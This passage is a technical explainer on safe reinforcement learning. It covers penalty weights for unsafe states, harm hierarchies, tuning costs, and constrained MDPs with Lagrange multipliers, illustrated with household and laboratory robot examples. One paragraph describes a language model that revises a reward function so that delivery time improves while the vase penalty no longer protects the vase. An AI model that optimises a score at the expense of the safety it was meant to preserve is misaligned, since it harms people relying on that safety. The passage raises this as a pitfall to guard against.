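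Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The hopper, ant and humanoid must not fall over, and the cheetah's head must not touch the ground. The standard tasks for the hopper, ant and humanoid give a small bonus at every step for staying upright, which the experimenters removed because it would have put part of the safety requirement into the task reward. The agent learned a model of its own movements, practised in that model for ten steps at a time, and recalculated $C$ from the lowest and highest rewards it had seen. Its returns were similar to or better than those of several competing safe methods, with a fraction of the violations.

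Those competing methods learned without a model, so some of the advantage may come from the agent falling over in rollouts of its learned model instead of in the simulator. Two other comparisons isolate the penalty better. The same kind of agent with $C = 0$ learned about as quickly but had more violations. When the experimenters fixed $C$ by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations and slower gains in reward.

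The same reasoning can also help an agent that learns from a fixed set of records without acting during training. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) uses it to decide how low the agent's estimate of an unsafe action's value must be to always stay below the estimate for a safe action. The penalty lowers the estimate and leaves the recorded rewards unchanged.

### Is there always a large enough penalty?

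*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty is enough to prevent avoidable failures, under mild assumptions about how the system moves. The proof concerns the *viability kernel*, the set of all states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. A car that can no longer brake in time is outside the kernel, even before it collides. If the penalty is large enough, every optimal policy that starts inside the kernel stays inside and earns as much task reward as any policy that never fails.

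They also prove that every larger penalty works. In their main setting each action has one definite result, so the best policy never fails, and its return is the same whether the penalty is 100 or a million. In the vase example, the robot with the unsteady arm incurs the penalty on one trip in a hundred no matter how careful it is. A larger penalty therefore lowers the expected return of every delivery, which is why a weight of 1,000 kept the robot in the kitchen.

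Even for deterministic systems, Massiani and colleagues advise against an arbitrarily large penalty. It may lead to poor exploration, and it can make the numerical problem harder to solve accurately. They expect the best choice in practice to be the smallest penalty that prevents avoidable failures, but they acknowledge that a designer often can't compute it. Their theorem is still useful to a designer with a simulator, who can keep doubling the penalty if failures continue. In a deterministic system, a large enough penalty makes failures that the agent can avoid no longer worth the reward.

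### When the safe action is risky too

Real robots slip, so a designer usually has to choose between a smaller and a larger risk. Thomas and colleagues outline how their bound might extend to this case. Let $q$ be the least probability that a risky action leads to harm within $H$ steps. Let $p$ be an upper limit on the probability of harm after a safe action, if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. They obtain two lower limits on $C$. With rewards from 0 to 1, the stricter one in the examples below is

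$$C > \frac{1-q\gamma^H}{q\gamma^H-p}$$

For $H=10$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $q=0.5$, $C$ must exceed 1.24 if a safe action carries a risk of at most 1%, compared with 0.11 when no chance is involved. If the safe action's risk may be as high as 40%, $C$ must exceed 10.5. The penalty now acts on the difference between two risks, so a smaller difference requires a larger penalty.

The denominator reaches zero at $p=0.452$, and beyond this point the argument gives no penalty. The extension therefore needs a clear gap between the risks of safe and risky actions. Thomas and colleagues remark that $q$ can never exceed $p$ under their definitions, which would rule out such a gap and make the condition impossible to meet. They present the extension only as a possibility and did not test it, and it would need an additional assumption to be useful.

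In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) define the *Minmax penalty* as the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy safe regardless of the task rewards. A policy is safe here if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, even if that probability stays above zero. Two properties of the environment determine how large this penalty might be. The *diameter* is the longest average time to finish among policies that eventually finish. The *controllability* is the smallest nonzero difference that the choice of policy can make to the probability of ending safely.

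Suppose the household robot can carry soup to the table quickly or slowly. The quick way takes 2 steps and ends in a spill on 20% of trips. The slow way takes 10 steps and ends in a spill on 10%. Each step costs 1 point, and there is no discounting. With a spill penalty of $w$, the expected returns are

$$\text{quick: } -2-0.2w \qquad\qquad \text{slow: } -10-0.1w$$

Slowing down is better if $0.1w$ exceeds 8, so $w$ must be above 80. The weight has to be more than ten times the 8 points the robot loses by slowing down, because slowing down prevents a spill on only one trip in ten. If it prevented a spill on one trip in a hundred, the weight would have to exceed 800.

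An earlier version of the work gave the threshold as

$$(R_{\min}-R_{\max}) \times \frac{\text{diameter}}{\text{controllability}}$$

In the soup example, the task rewards range from −1 to 0, the diameter is 10 and the controllability is 0.1, so the formula gives −100. A penalty of more than 100 is enough for any task rewards in this range, even if every quick step had a reward of 0 and every slow step had a reward of −1.

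In the earlier version, Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claimed that any smaller penalty would make the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task rewards were. The soup example contradicts this, because the robot still chooses the slow way with a penalty of 90, which is below 100. If the task gave it no reason to hurry, it would need hardly any penalty. In the 2024 version, they use diameter and controllability only to give upper and lower bounds on the Minmax penalty, and they prove that estimating it accurately is NP-hard. No known method for solving NP-hard problems stays fast as the problems grow, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A designer can therefore use the formula as a cautious estimate, but not as proof that a smaller penalty would fail.

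The simplest demonstration by Nangue Tasse and colleagues uses a *chain-walk*, an environment with only a few states. They found the best policy for each of a range of penalties and recorded its failure rate and the time needed to learn it. Small penalties could lead to unsafe policies, and large ones to longer training. In a grid with lava, the agent estimated its own penalty while learning and chose a short or long route depending on how often it slipped. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, this method learned safer policies than the methods they compared it with, and it completed the task when it could do so without giving up safety. They note that many earlier methods allow a fairly large total cost, such as 25, and so never aim for the lowest possible risk.

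*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) reduces the method to a single rule. The agent tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty for every unsafe transition. A state's value is the return the agent expects from that state onward. The designer has no extra number to tune, and the rule works with any reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates state values. The paper reports that agents learned safe policies with this rule in complex simulated control tasks.

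For the vase, this rule would give a penalty of about 10, which is more than enough. It would fail for the soup, where the values range from about 0 down to −10, or slightly lower once the agent takes spills into account. The penalty would settle at around 10, but the robot needs one above 80 before it slows down. The range of values reflects how much the agent could gain by taking a risk, but not how much caution would reduce that risk. The rule is therefore a good starting point only where careful behaviour prevents most of the harm.

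A penalty of this kind is also the same for every unsafe state. If breaking a vase and hitting a child carry the same penalty, a robot that can avoid only one of them has no reason to prefer breaking the vase.

### Ranking harms by severity

A designer who wants the robot to prefer the lesser harm needs several penalties in the right order. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, set them by repeated multiplication. Their agents have to reach a goal region while keeping out of other regions, some of which are worse than others. An ordinary step costs a small amount, such as 0.1. Each more serious kind of behaviour costs the previous amount times a *penalty multiplier*. With a multiplier of 50, the hierarchy would be:

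| Behaviour | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Taking an ordinary step | 0.1 |
| Crossing a bad region | 5 |
| Crossing one of the worst regions, or ending in a bad place | 250 |
| Ending in the worst way | 12,500 |

When no chance is involved, the multiplier is the longest detour, in steps, that the agent will take to avoid a bad region. At 50, a robot takes a detour of 49 steps but not one of 60. For a strict ranking, in which the robot never accepts a greater harm to save steps or avoid lesser harms, the multiplier must be larger than any detour or number of lesser harms that avoiding the greater harm could require. Leahy and colleagues note that the designer usually doesn't know in advance how large that is, and may have to estimate it from experience or choose a very large multiplier.

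The penalties grow exponentially with the number of levels. With three multiplications, as in the table, the top penalty is 125,000 times the step penalty. A fourth would raise it to 6.25 million times the step penalty, or 625,000 points. In a large building, where a detour could take 500 steps, four multiplications by 500 would make the top penalty 62.5 billion times the step penalty.

Computers can store such numbers, but learning from them is harder. A neural network has to estimate returns that may contain both the 0.1 for a step and the 625,000 for the worst harm. An error of one part in 100,000 in the larger figure is 6.25 points, more than the whole penalty for crossing a bad region. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can also represent values near 625,000 only in increments of 0.0625, so it barely registers the penalty for a single step. Leahy and colleagues say their hierarchy must stop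 at the limits of machine arithmetic, but in practice the network's errors are likely to matter sooner.

Their theory assumes that each action has a definite result, so it leaves out a further difficulty caused by chance. A one-in-a-thousand risk of a harm with a penalty of 625,000 has an expected penalty of 625. An agent would rather cross two of the worst regions, for a total penalty of 500, than accept that risk. The designer might want this if the top harm is a death, but the multiplier came from counting steps, and nobody chose it with this trade-off in mind.

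### When penalties add up

Most designs don't use a strict hierarchy but give every penalty its own weight and add them all up. *RL2* (2024), which concerns the management of local electricity networks, writes the usual formula as

$$r' = \beta_r\, r - \sum_{n=1}^{N} \beta_n\, c_n$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $c_n$ is the $n$th penalty and each $\beta$ is a weight. Only the ratios between the weights matter for the best policy, since doubling all of them doubles every return. A design with ten penalties therefore has ten numbers to choose.

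The sum can be wrong even if each weight is reasonable by itself. One problem is *double counting*, where a single event triggers several penalties. Suppose the designer of the laboratory robot considers a fire worse than a release of toxic gas, and sets a penalty of 40 for the fire and 20 for the gas. The list also contains a penalty of 20 for mixing incompatible reagents and one of 10 for using an unrinsed flask. Pouring acid onto bleach residue triggers all three smaller penalties, for a total of 50, so a robot that has to choose between the two accidents will choose the fire. The hazard lists described earlier make double counting likely, because they contain both causes and consequences and often include several routes to the same accident.

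The designer could apply only the largest penalty that applies in each step. Pouring the acid would then lose the robot 20 points, and the ranking would be right again. But once the robot has set something on fire, it could also release the gas in the same step without losing any more points. The designer could instead penalise only the consequence and not its causes. This works if a sensor detects the consequence soon enough to avoid the delay problem described above.

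Penalties for separate events also interfere with one another, because they add up. Suppose a robot passes ten hazards on the way from the kitchen to the living room, each with a penalty weight of 100, and has a 1% chance of running into each one even when it is careful. Any single penalty lowers its return by an average of 1 point per trip, so a delivery that earns 7.86 is still worthwhile. All ten together lower it by 10 points, so the robot stays in the kitchen. A designer who tested each penalty separately would not find this problem.

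A penalty that prevents a harm can become too small when someone changes a different number. For example, raising the reward for a delivery from 10 to 20 gets the robot working again, because a trip now earns 15.7. But it also doubles the gain from driving straight through the vase, so the vase's penalty must now exceed 0.71 instead of 0.36. If the designer had set it to 0.5, the robot will drive through the vase again.

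Interactions like these are what make tuning expensive. If the designer considers five candidate values for each of ten weights, there are

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

possible settings. At one hour of training per setting, a single computer would need about 1,115 years to try them all, and a thousand computers would need more than a year. Training also involves chance, so a careful designer repeats each run: Thomas and colleagues averaged five, and the comparisons in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* used ten. If the weights did not interact, the designer could tune them one at a time with about 41 runs, starting from one setting and trying the four other values of each weight in turn.

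A designer doesn't have to try all 9.8 million settings, though, because only one needs to be good enough. If 5% of all settings are acceptable, 60 random attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one. The length of the search depends on how precise each weight has to be. If four of the five values work for every weight, regardless of the others, about 11% of the settings are acceptable and the search is easy. If only two of the five work, about one setting in 9,500 is acceptable, and adding a penalty makes the search two and a half times as long.

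Thomas and colleagues' experiments suggest that even a single weight can be sensitive to the task. For each simulated robot, they tuned the competing methods by trying values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. One method subtracts a weighted estimate of risk from the reward, and its best weight was 10 for the hopper, cheetah and humanoid, and 1 for the ant. Another uses a multiplier that adjusts itself during training, but it still has a setting to tune, and the chosen value was 1,000 for the hopper and cheetah and 1 for the ant and humanoid. The robots differ only in their bodies and in what counts as a violation, yet the chosen values span the whole range tried.

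### One reward for a thousand robots

A far larger experiment in teaching robots to walk had much more encouraging results. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) introduces GENBOT-1K, a collection of 1,012 simulated robots made up of 348 humanoids, 332 four-legged robots and 332 six-legged ones. A program generated them by varying limb size, the number of knees and the range of the joints. The researchers trained a separate policy for each robot in the training set, using the same reward function each time. Its penalty terms discourage jittery movement and excessive contact with the ground, among other things.

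The researchers used the same training settings for all robots of one class instead of tuning them for each robot, so at most three sets of settings covered the entire collection. Training took about five days on 160 graphics processors. The researchers then trained a single network to imitate the policies of 817 robots. This network could make two real robots walk that it had never controlled before, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid Unitree H1. When the researchers restricted the movement of one of the Go2's knees, it walked with a stable limp.

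This project is strong evidence that one set of penalties can work for many robot bodies, since it would hardly have been feasible if each robot had needed its own weights. The robots did collect different amounts of reward. Humanoids, for example, are less stable and press harder on the ground, which changes the size of the contact term because the formula does not adjust for it. Training still worked despite this, so the penalties evidently did not have to be finely balanced.

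But the 1,012 robots all had the same task, moving at a commanded speed, and much the same hazards. The weights had to work across different bodies, but not with a new hazard or a second task. Their penalties also largely support the task, since a robot that jitters and stumbles doesn't walk well. Sparing a vase or rinsing a flask, by contrast, takes time away from the task, so the size of the penalty determines whether the agent does it. A designer can probably reuse the weights for smooth movement from one household robot to the next, but should recheck the weight for the vase whenever the reward for a delivery changes.

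### Reward terms from a language model

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, could do some of this work. *RL2* proposes using one to assist safe reinforcement learning in electricity networks, where operators must stay within technical limits while managing the power supply. In a typical arrangement, the model reads a description of the task and writes the reward function as code, a trainer runs the agent with it, and the model revises the function's terms and weights based on the results.

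This has an advantage over random search because the model can use the explanation as well as the score. If the report shows that the household robot never leaves the kitchen, the model can reasonably reduce the penalties or raise the reward for deliveries instead of trying 60 settings. Each revision still requires a training run. And if the model adds a new term after every accident, the penalties are likely to overlap and count the same event twice.

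Whether the result is safer depends on the score that guides the revisions. Suppose the score is the average delivery time and the model reduces the vase's penalty from 0.5 to 0.2. The robot now drives straight through the vase and delivers each cup four steps sooner. This improves the score, so the revision is kept, even though the penalty no longer protects the vase. To prevent this, the designer has to count broken vases separately and reject any revision that increases the count. Showing that a language model writes better-performing rewards therefore doesn't show that it writes safer ones, unless the harms are reported alongside the performance.

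## Setting limits on harm instead of weights

A designer who tunes a penalty weight often has a target accident rate in mind, such as one broken vase per thousand deliveries, and adjusts the weight until the trained robot comes close to that rate. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the designer specifies the rate, and the training algorithm searches for the weight.

A CMDP can have several cost functions $c_1,\dots,c_K$, each with its own budget $d_k$. The expected total cost of a policy is

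$$J_{c_k}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma_c^{\,t}\, c_k(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

and the policy is *feasible* if $J_{c_k}(\pi)\le d_k$ for every $k$. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the cost its own discount factor $\gamma_c$, which is useful for delayed harms. For the tube that bursts 500 steps after the laboratory robot seals it, a factor of 0.9999 preserves 95% of the harm's weight, while the task reward can keep a lower factor.

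### Two routes and one budget

Suppose the household robot has two routes to the living room. The fast one earns a reward of 10 but always knocks over a glass, which has a cost of 1. The slow one earns 6 and has no cost. The designer sets a cost budget of 0.25 per delivery.

If the robot takes the fast route with probability $p$, its expected reward is $6+4p$ and its expected cost is $p$. The reward rises with $p$, so the robot should use the whole budget by taking the fast route a quarter of the time, which gives an expected reward of 7.

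No fixed penalty weight singles out this policy. With a weight of $w$, the fast route is worth $10-w$ and the slow one 6. The robot always goes fast if $w$ is below 4 and always goes slow if it is above 4. At exactly 4 the routes are equally good, so every mixture of them is optimal, not only the one that meets the budget. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy with no random choices, but a CMDP may not, as Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

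The robot in this example meets its budget even though it knocks over 250 glasses in 1,000 deliveries. A designer who finds that unacceptable should set the budget to 0, but then any penalty weight above 4 would produce the same policy. A constraint is most useful when some harm is tolerable or unavoidable. For example, the robot with the unsteady arm clips the vase on one trip in a hundred however careful it is, so it could never make deliveries on a budget of 0.

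### How the algorithm finds the weight

The usual method gives each constraint a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda_k \ge 0$, a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. It combines the return and the constraints in one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\sum_k \lambda_k\big(J_{c_k}(\pi)-d_k\big)$$

The algorithm changes the policy to raise $L$ and the multipliers to lower it. With one constraint, each round has three steps:

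1. Improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with $r-\lambda c$ as the reward.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost $J_c$.
3. Replace $\lambda$ with $\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

The penalty therefore grows while the robot is over budget and shrinks while it is under budget. The table follows the two-route example, starting from $\lambda=0$. It uses a large step size of 3 to keep the table short and assumes that the robot finds the best policy in every round.

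| Round | $\lambda$ | Best route | Cost | Next $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fast | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.25 | fast | 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | slow | 0 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 3.75 | fast | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | slow | 0 | 5.25 |
| 6 | 5.25 | slow | 0 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 4.5 | slow | 0 | 3.75 |

Round 8 is the same as round 4, and the cycle repeats. The robot goes fast in one round out of four, so the average over the cycle is exactly right, with a cost of 0.25 and a reward of 7. But no single round produces the right policy. A designer who stops training after round 4 and installs the result gets a robot that knocks over a glass on every delivery. Choosing at random among the cycle's four policies before each delivery would solve this.

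A neural network changes more gradually than the robot in the table, but it can oscillate for the same reason, because the multiplier responds only after the cost has gone wrong. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, reduce this lag with a correction that acts only while the policy is over budget. The effective multiplier becomes

$$\lambda+\alpha\, w\,\max(0,\ J_c-d)$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the correction. The factor $w$ is small where a slight change in the policy has a large effect on the cost, which keeps the algorithm from overshooting. In round 4 of the example, with $\alpha$ and $w$ both equal to 1, the robot would take the fast route half the time instead of always. At that point the effective multiplier is $3.75+0.25=4$, and going fast more often no longer pays.

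Belouadah and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated tasks, each with a cost budget of 25, and its final average cost was within budget on all of them. The standard method with a multiplier ended over budget on four tasks, by 5.5 on one with a swimming robot and by less than 2 on the other three. The new method did not always get the highest reward. On a running task, another algorithm got about 40% more reward while staying within budget.

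Designers can also use the multiplier to judge how much the constraint limits reward. In the example it hovers around 4, which is the reward the robot would gain for each unit of extra budget. A designer who sees a multiplier of 4,000 knows that the constraint greatly limits the reward the robot can earn from the task, or that the robot cannot meet it.

The multiplier also adapts when someone changes the task reward. If both routes earned twice as much, the multiplier would settle around 8 and the best mixture would stay the same. With a fixed penalty, doubling the delivery reward made the robot go through the vase again.

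### What should the limit apply to?

Average harm can be the same whether an agent causes a small harm on every run or a large harm on a few. Suppose laboratory robot A spills 0.25 millilitres of solvent on every run, while robot B spills nothing on 99 runs and 25 millilitres on the hundredth. Both average 0.25 millilitres per run, so they meet the same budget. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that a CMDP can use other kinds of limit, and some of these distinguish between the two robots.

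A *chance constraint* limits the probability that the total cost of a run reaches some level $C$:

$$P\Big(\sum_t c_t \ge C\Big)\le \delta$$

If at most 0.5% of runs may spill 10 millilitres or more, robot A passes and robot B fails. But the constraint doesn't limit how much those runs spill. If the designer allowed 2%, robot B would pass, even if its hundredth run spilled 2.5 litres.

A limit on the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost of the worst runs (for example, the worst 5%), takes the size of a spill into account. For robot A this is still 0.25 millilitres. For robot B it is 5 millilitres, because the worst five runs in a hundred contain one spill of 25 millilitres and four of nothing. If the spill were 2.5 litres, the CVaR would be 500 millilitres. However, the estimate depends on few runs. The worst 1% of 10,000 runs is only 100 runs, and the most serious possible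 accident may not be among them.

A *per-state constraint* requires the expected cost of the next action to stay below a limit in every state:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,[c(s,a)]\le d \quad\text{for every state } s$$

If the limit applies only to average harm, the household robot could be careful in empty rooms and cause all the permitted harm beside a child. A per-state constraint prevents this by limiting the expected harm in each state, but it still averages over the actions the robot might choose. The strictest version in the survey by Wachi and colleagues therefore requires harm to stay below its limit at every time step with probability 1. This is possible only if no random disturbance can push the robot over the limit, and designers often enforce it with an action filter.

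| Limit on | Robot A | Robot B | Suitable hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a run | 0.25 ml | 0.25 ml | Frequent minor harms that add up, such as wear or noise |
| Chance of 10 ml or more in a run | 0% | 1% | All-or-nothing harms, such as a broken vase |
| Average of the worst 5% of runs (CVaR) | 0.25 ml | 5 ml | Harms that are occasionally very large, such as a toxic release |
| Cost in any one step | at most 0.25 ml | 25 ml, if spilled at once | Fixed physical limits, such as force on a person |

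A designer who wants a chance constraint can sometimes use an average one instead. Wachi and colleagues note that training directly on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is hard, and that most methods rely on approximations or extra assumptions. One approximation uses the inequality

$$P(\text{at least one unsafe step})\le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

A budget averaging 0.01 unsafe steps per run therefore guarantees that at most 1% of runs contain any. In practice, the limit can be much stricter than 1%. If a typical contact with a person lasts 20 steps, the same budget allows contact on only 0.05% of runs.

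### A temperature limit in a reactor

The choice between these limits matters in a chemical reactor. Suppose an agent controls the cooling of a tank in which a reaction gives off heat. The product decomposes above 90°C, but each extra degree raises the yield by half a percentage point. The agent can hold any target temperature, but the readings vary around it with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. We assume for now that they are normally distributed.

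If the constraint is that the average temperature must not exceed 90°C, the agent sets its target at 90°C. This meets the constraint, but half of all readings are above 90°C. If each reading may have at most a 1% chance of exceeding the limit, the agent must set its target 2.33 standard deviations lower, at 85.3°C.

The designer probably cares about whole batches, because one hot spell can ruin a batch. Suppose a batch has 100 readings and at most 1% of batches may go over the limit. By the inequality above, it is enough for each reading to have a 0.01% chance of exceeding 90°C. That requires a margin of 3.72 standard deviations, which lowers the target to 82.6°C and reduces the yield by 3.7 percentage points compared with a target of 90°C. The margin is larger than necessary, because a tank that is too hot at one reading tends to be too hot at the next, which concentrates the violations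 in fewer batches.

Better cooling would help more than a better penalty could. If it reduced the standard deviation of the temperature to 1°C, the same safety requirement would allow a target of 86.3°C, which would recover half of the lost yield.

The normal distribution is the weak point of this calculation. Many reactions speed up and release heat faster as they get hotter, which can lead to a *thermal runaway*, where the cooling can no longer keep up. Large upward deviations are then much more common than the distribution predicts. A cost that counts readings above 90°C would also treat 91°C and 130°C alike. For a runaway, the designer could limit the CVaR of the peak temperature, or constrain an earlier cause by requiring that the reaction never gives off heat faster than the cooling system can remove it. By the time the thermometer shows 90°C, the tank may already be in an irrecoverable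 state, as described in the previous section.

### The case for separating safety from reward

Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safety requirements. They argue mainly that a designer who uses a penalty has to choose a trade-off between the task and the hazard, and can't check before training whether the size of the penalty matches the requirement. The bounds on fixed penalties weaken this argument for a harm that must never happen and that the agent can always avoid, but they don't help a designer who wants to limit harm to a particular rate.

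A second argument is that even a perfect weight makes only the final policy safe, so the agent can still cause harm during training. A CMDP doesn't solve this by itself. In the two-route example, the multiplier starts at 0 and the robot knocks over a glass in each of the first two rounds. The designer needs an algorithm that satisfies the constraint while it learns, and a way to measure whether it does.

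Ray and colleagues also observe that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which more caution brings no useful benefit. A robot that passes a metre from the vase doesn't become meaningfully safer at two metres. The budget marks that point, while a penalty that shrinks with distance still gives the robot a reason to move farther away. This is a good argument against penalties on distance, but a penalty for contact alone also gives the robot no reason to move farther away once it is clear of the vase.

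Safety Gym was built to compare algorithms on tasks where a simulated robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. The robot is a simple point, a car or a four-legged "Doggo". The obstacles include fragile vases, moving objects and circles on the floor that the robot must not enter, and their positions change in every episode. Safety Gym has 18 environments with constraints. The robot receives a cost of 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction, and the limit is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

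The researchers trained each algorithm three times in each environment. The reference was PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which did not take costs into account. PPO-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, and TRPO-Lagrangian adds one to TRPO, a related algorithm. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead calculates a new penalty weight at every update, using an approximation of how the update will change the cost.

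| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

All figures are relative to PPO, and the violation is the amount by which the final policy's cost exceeds the budget. For example, if the budget were 25 and PPO had a cost of 125, PPO would be 100 over budget. A violation of 0.026 would then mean a cost of 27.6, and a violation of 0.593 a cost of 84.3. CPO's return was more than three times that of PPO-Lagrangian, but CPO achieved it by breaking the constraint.

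The *cost rate* measures safety during training as the total cost divided by the total number of steps. Ray and colleagues prefer it to a count of broken constraints because it includes every unsafe event, even those within the budget. They admit that it can't distinguish a steady cost from one that swings between extremes. An agent whose cost matched the budget throughout training would have a cost rate of $25/1{,}000=0.025$. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, so even this agent would have taken 250,000 unsafe steps.

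These results from 2019 are now mostly of historical interest. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned a normalised return of 0.0, so the robot stayed within or close to its budget by achieving almost nothing. CPO has also done much better since. In the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, CPO's cost was 26.9 against a budget of 25 on one task, in which a point robot has to reach a goal.

Safety Gym can report a separate cost for each kind of obstacle, but the experiments combined them into one. A step in contact with a moving object added the same cost as a step inside a marked circle, and a step with both added no more than a step with one. The agent could therefore use its entire cost allowance on whichever hazard was most convenient. A designer who considers a child more important than a vase needs a separate constraint for each.

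### What becomes easier to set

Roy and colleagues measured how hard it is to meet several behavioural requirements with penalties. Their agent, a video-game character, had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights, and several gave good results. They then also required the agent to stay out of lava 99% of the time, and only two of the 49 combinations of weights met both requirements with good performance on the task. When they added a limit on running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations succeeded.

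They then replaced the weights with constraints on how often each event may happen. If the cost is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, its average per step is the event's frequency, so the designer can set the limit to 0.01 for "at most 1% of the time" without a trial run to find a sensible scale. When given only one constraint at a time, the agent met each of the five.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to real robots in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*. They trained walking controllers for seven simulated robots, six four-legged and one two-legged, weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms. The reward had only three terms, for following a speed command, saving effort and moving smoothly. Eleven constraints covered the rest. Six limited how often something undesirable happened, such as a joint leaving its permitted range or the body touching the ground. The other five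 limited an average, such as how fast the feet slipped.

Many of these limits have physical units. An engineer who wants the robot to lift its feet by more than 10 centimetres enters 0.1 metres, and the permitted joint speeds and forces come directly from the robot's description file. Kim and colleagues retuned only one reward weight between robots, the one for effort, which varied by a factor of 30. They also adjusted some limits for size and shape. They chose two of the thresholds from training logs, and set the two-legged robot's hip range after watching videos of it walking.

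They also compared penalties and constraints on a small example, a simulated robot that walked forward but bumped its body on the ground, slipped and ignored the required gait. With penalties, they needed nine training runs. The weight for bumping had to rise from 1 to 10,000. A weight of 10,000 for slipping then slowed the robot down, so they reduced it to 1,000. The penalty for the wrong gait then made the slipping slightly worse again. With constraints, they needed three runs, one for each problem, and the robot walked a little better. Better initial guesses could have saved some of the nine runs, but not the ones in which one penalty interfered with another.

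Kim and colleagues tuned both designs for a robot called Raibo, then applied them to Anymal C, which is about twice as heavy and has different legs. The only adjustment was an automatic correction for weight. The constrained design worked about as well as before. The design with twelve reward terms followed commands poorly, and the robot's legs drifted from their normal posture because the penalty meant to prevent this was too small for the new body. One reward function can still work across many bodies, as the thousand generated robots in the previous section show.

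Doubling the reward weight for effort or smoothness changed the robot's movements as intended, and the robot still met every limit. In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, the real Raibo also stayed well within its limits for joint angle, speed and torque, the three that its sensors could check.

The limit for most undesirable events was 0.025, or 2.5% of the time. The controller makes 100 decisions a second, so the limit allows the body to touch the ground in two or three of them. In simulation, Raibo's actual rate was less than a tenth of the limit. This limit is acceptable when the only harm is scraped metal, but it would be far too high for contact with a person.

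### Training with many constraints

Covering a list of hazards can take far more than eleven constraints, and constraints can be hard to meet together even when each is easy to meet separately. When Roy and colleagues imposed all five of their constraints at once, the agent obeyed every one but stopped trying to reach the goal, because any step towards it broke some constraint.

They solved this by adding a constraint that the agent must reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The task then had its own multiplier, which grew while the agent was failing. They also scaled all the multipliers so that their sum stayed below 1. Without this scaling, the multiplier for a single impossible constraint, such as never touching the ground, grew until learning collapsed. With both changes, the agent reached the goal and met all five constraints. However, the success constraint gives the task the same status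 as safety, so if the agent can't satisfy every constraint, it won't necessarily sacrifice the task rather than safety.

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, went further and removed the reward. Their robot, which has six telescopic legs with wheels, must stand up from an arbitrary pose. Twelve constraints specify the final positions of its leg joints, and others forbid falling over, hitting the floor with the body and swinging a leg too fast. The multipliers weight these constraints against each other. The robot learned to stand up in simulation and then did so in reality, whereas policies trained with five hand-written reward functions did not reach the target pose. Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that no reward function could work. The experiment shows that an algorithm can balance well over a dozen constraints, but the method abandons the separation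 that Ray and colleagues argued for, since "stand up" and "don't hit the floor" now have the same form.

One reason for the difficulty is that constraints can pull the policy in opposite directions. An algorithm improves a neural network by following a *gradient*, the direction of change that helps most. Suppose the household robot carries soup between a laptop on its left and a child on its right. The gradient for the laptop constraint is $(1, 0.2)$ and the one for the child constraint is $(-1, 0.2)$, where the first number means "further right" and the second means "slower". They add up to $(0, 0.4)$, so the sideways parts cancel and the robot only slows down a little. If one constraint's multiplier is much larger, the robot moves away from that hazard and towards the other. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) identifies such conflicts as a weakness of methods that add a multiplier or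 a separate cost estimate for each constraint.

Computation is a smaller obstacle than it once was. Kim and colleagues found that the time for each CPO update grew in proportion to the number of constraints. Their own method hardly slowed down. It adds a term to the objective for each constraint, $\log(d-J_c)/t$, which falls steeply as the cost approaches the budget. In effect, each constraint has a penalty weight of

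$$\frac{1}{t\,(d-J_c)}$$

With $t=100$, the weight is 0.01 when 1 unit of budget remains and 1 when 0.01 remains. The logarithm is defined only while the cost is below the budget, and an untrained robot's cost is usually far above it. The algorithm therefore starts with a temporary budget slightly above the current cost and lowers it as the robot improves. A single network predicted all the costs. With ten constraints, this took 0.23 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for ten separate networks.

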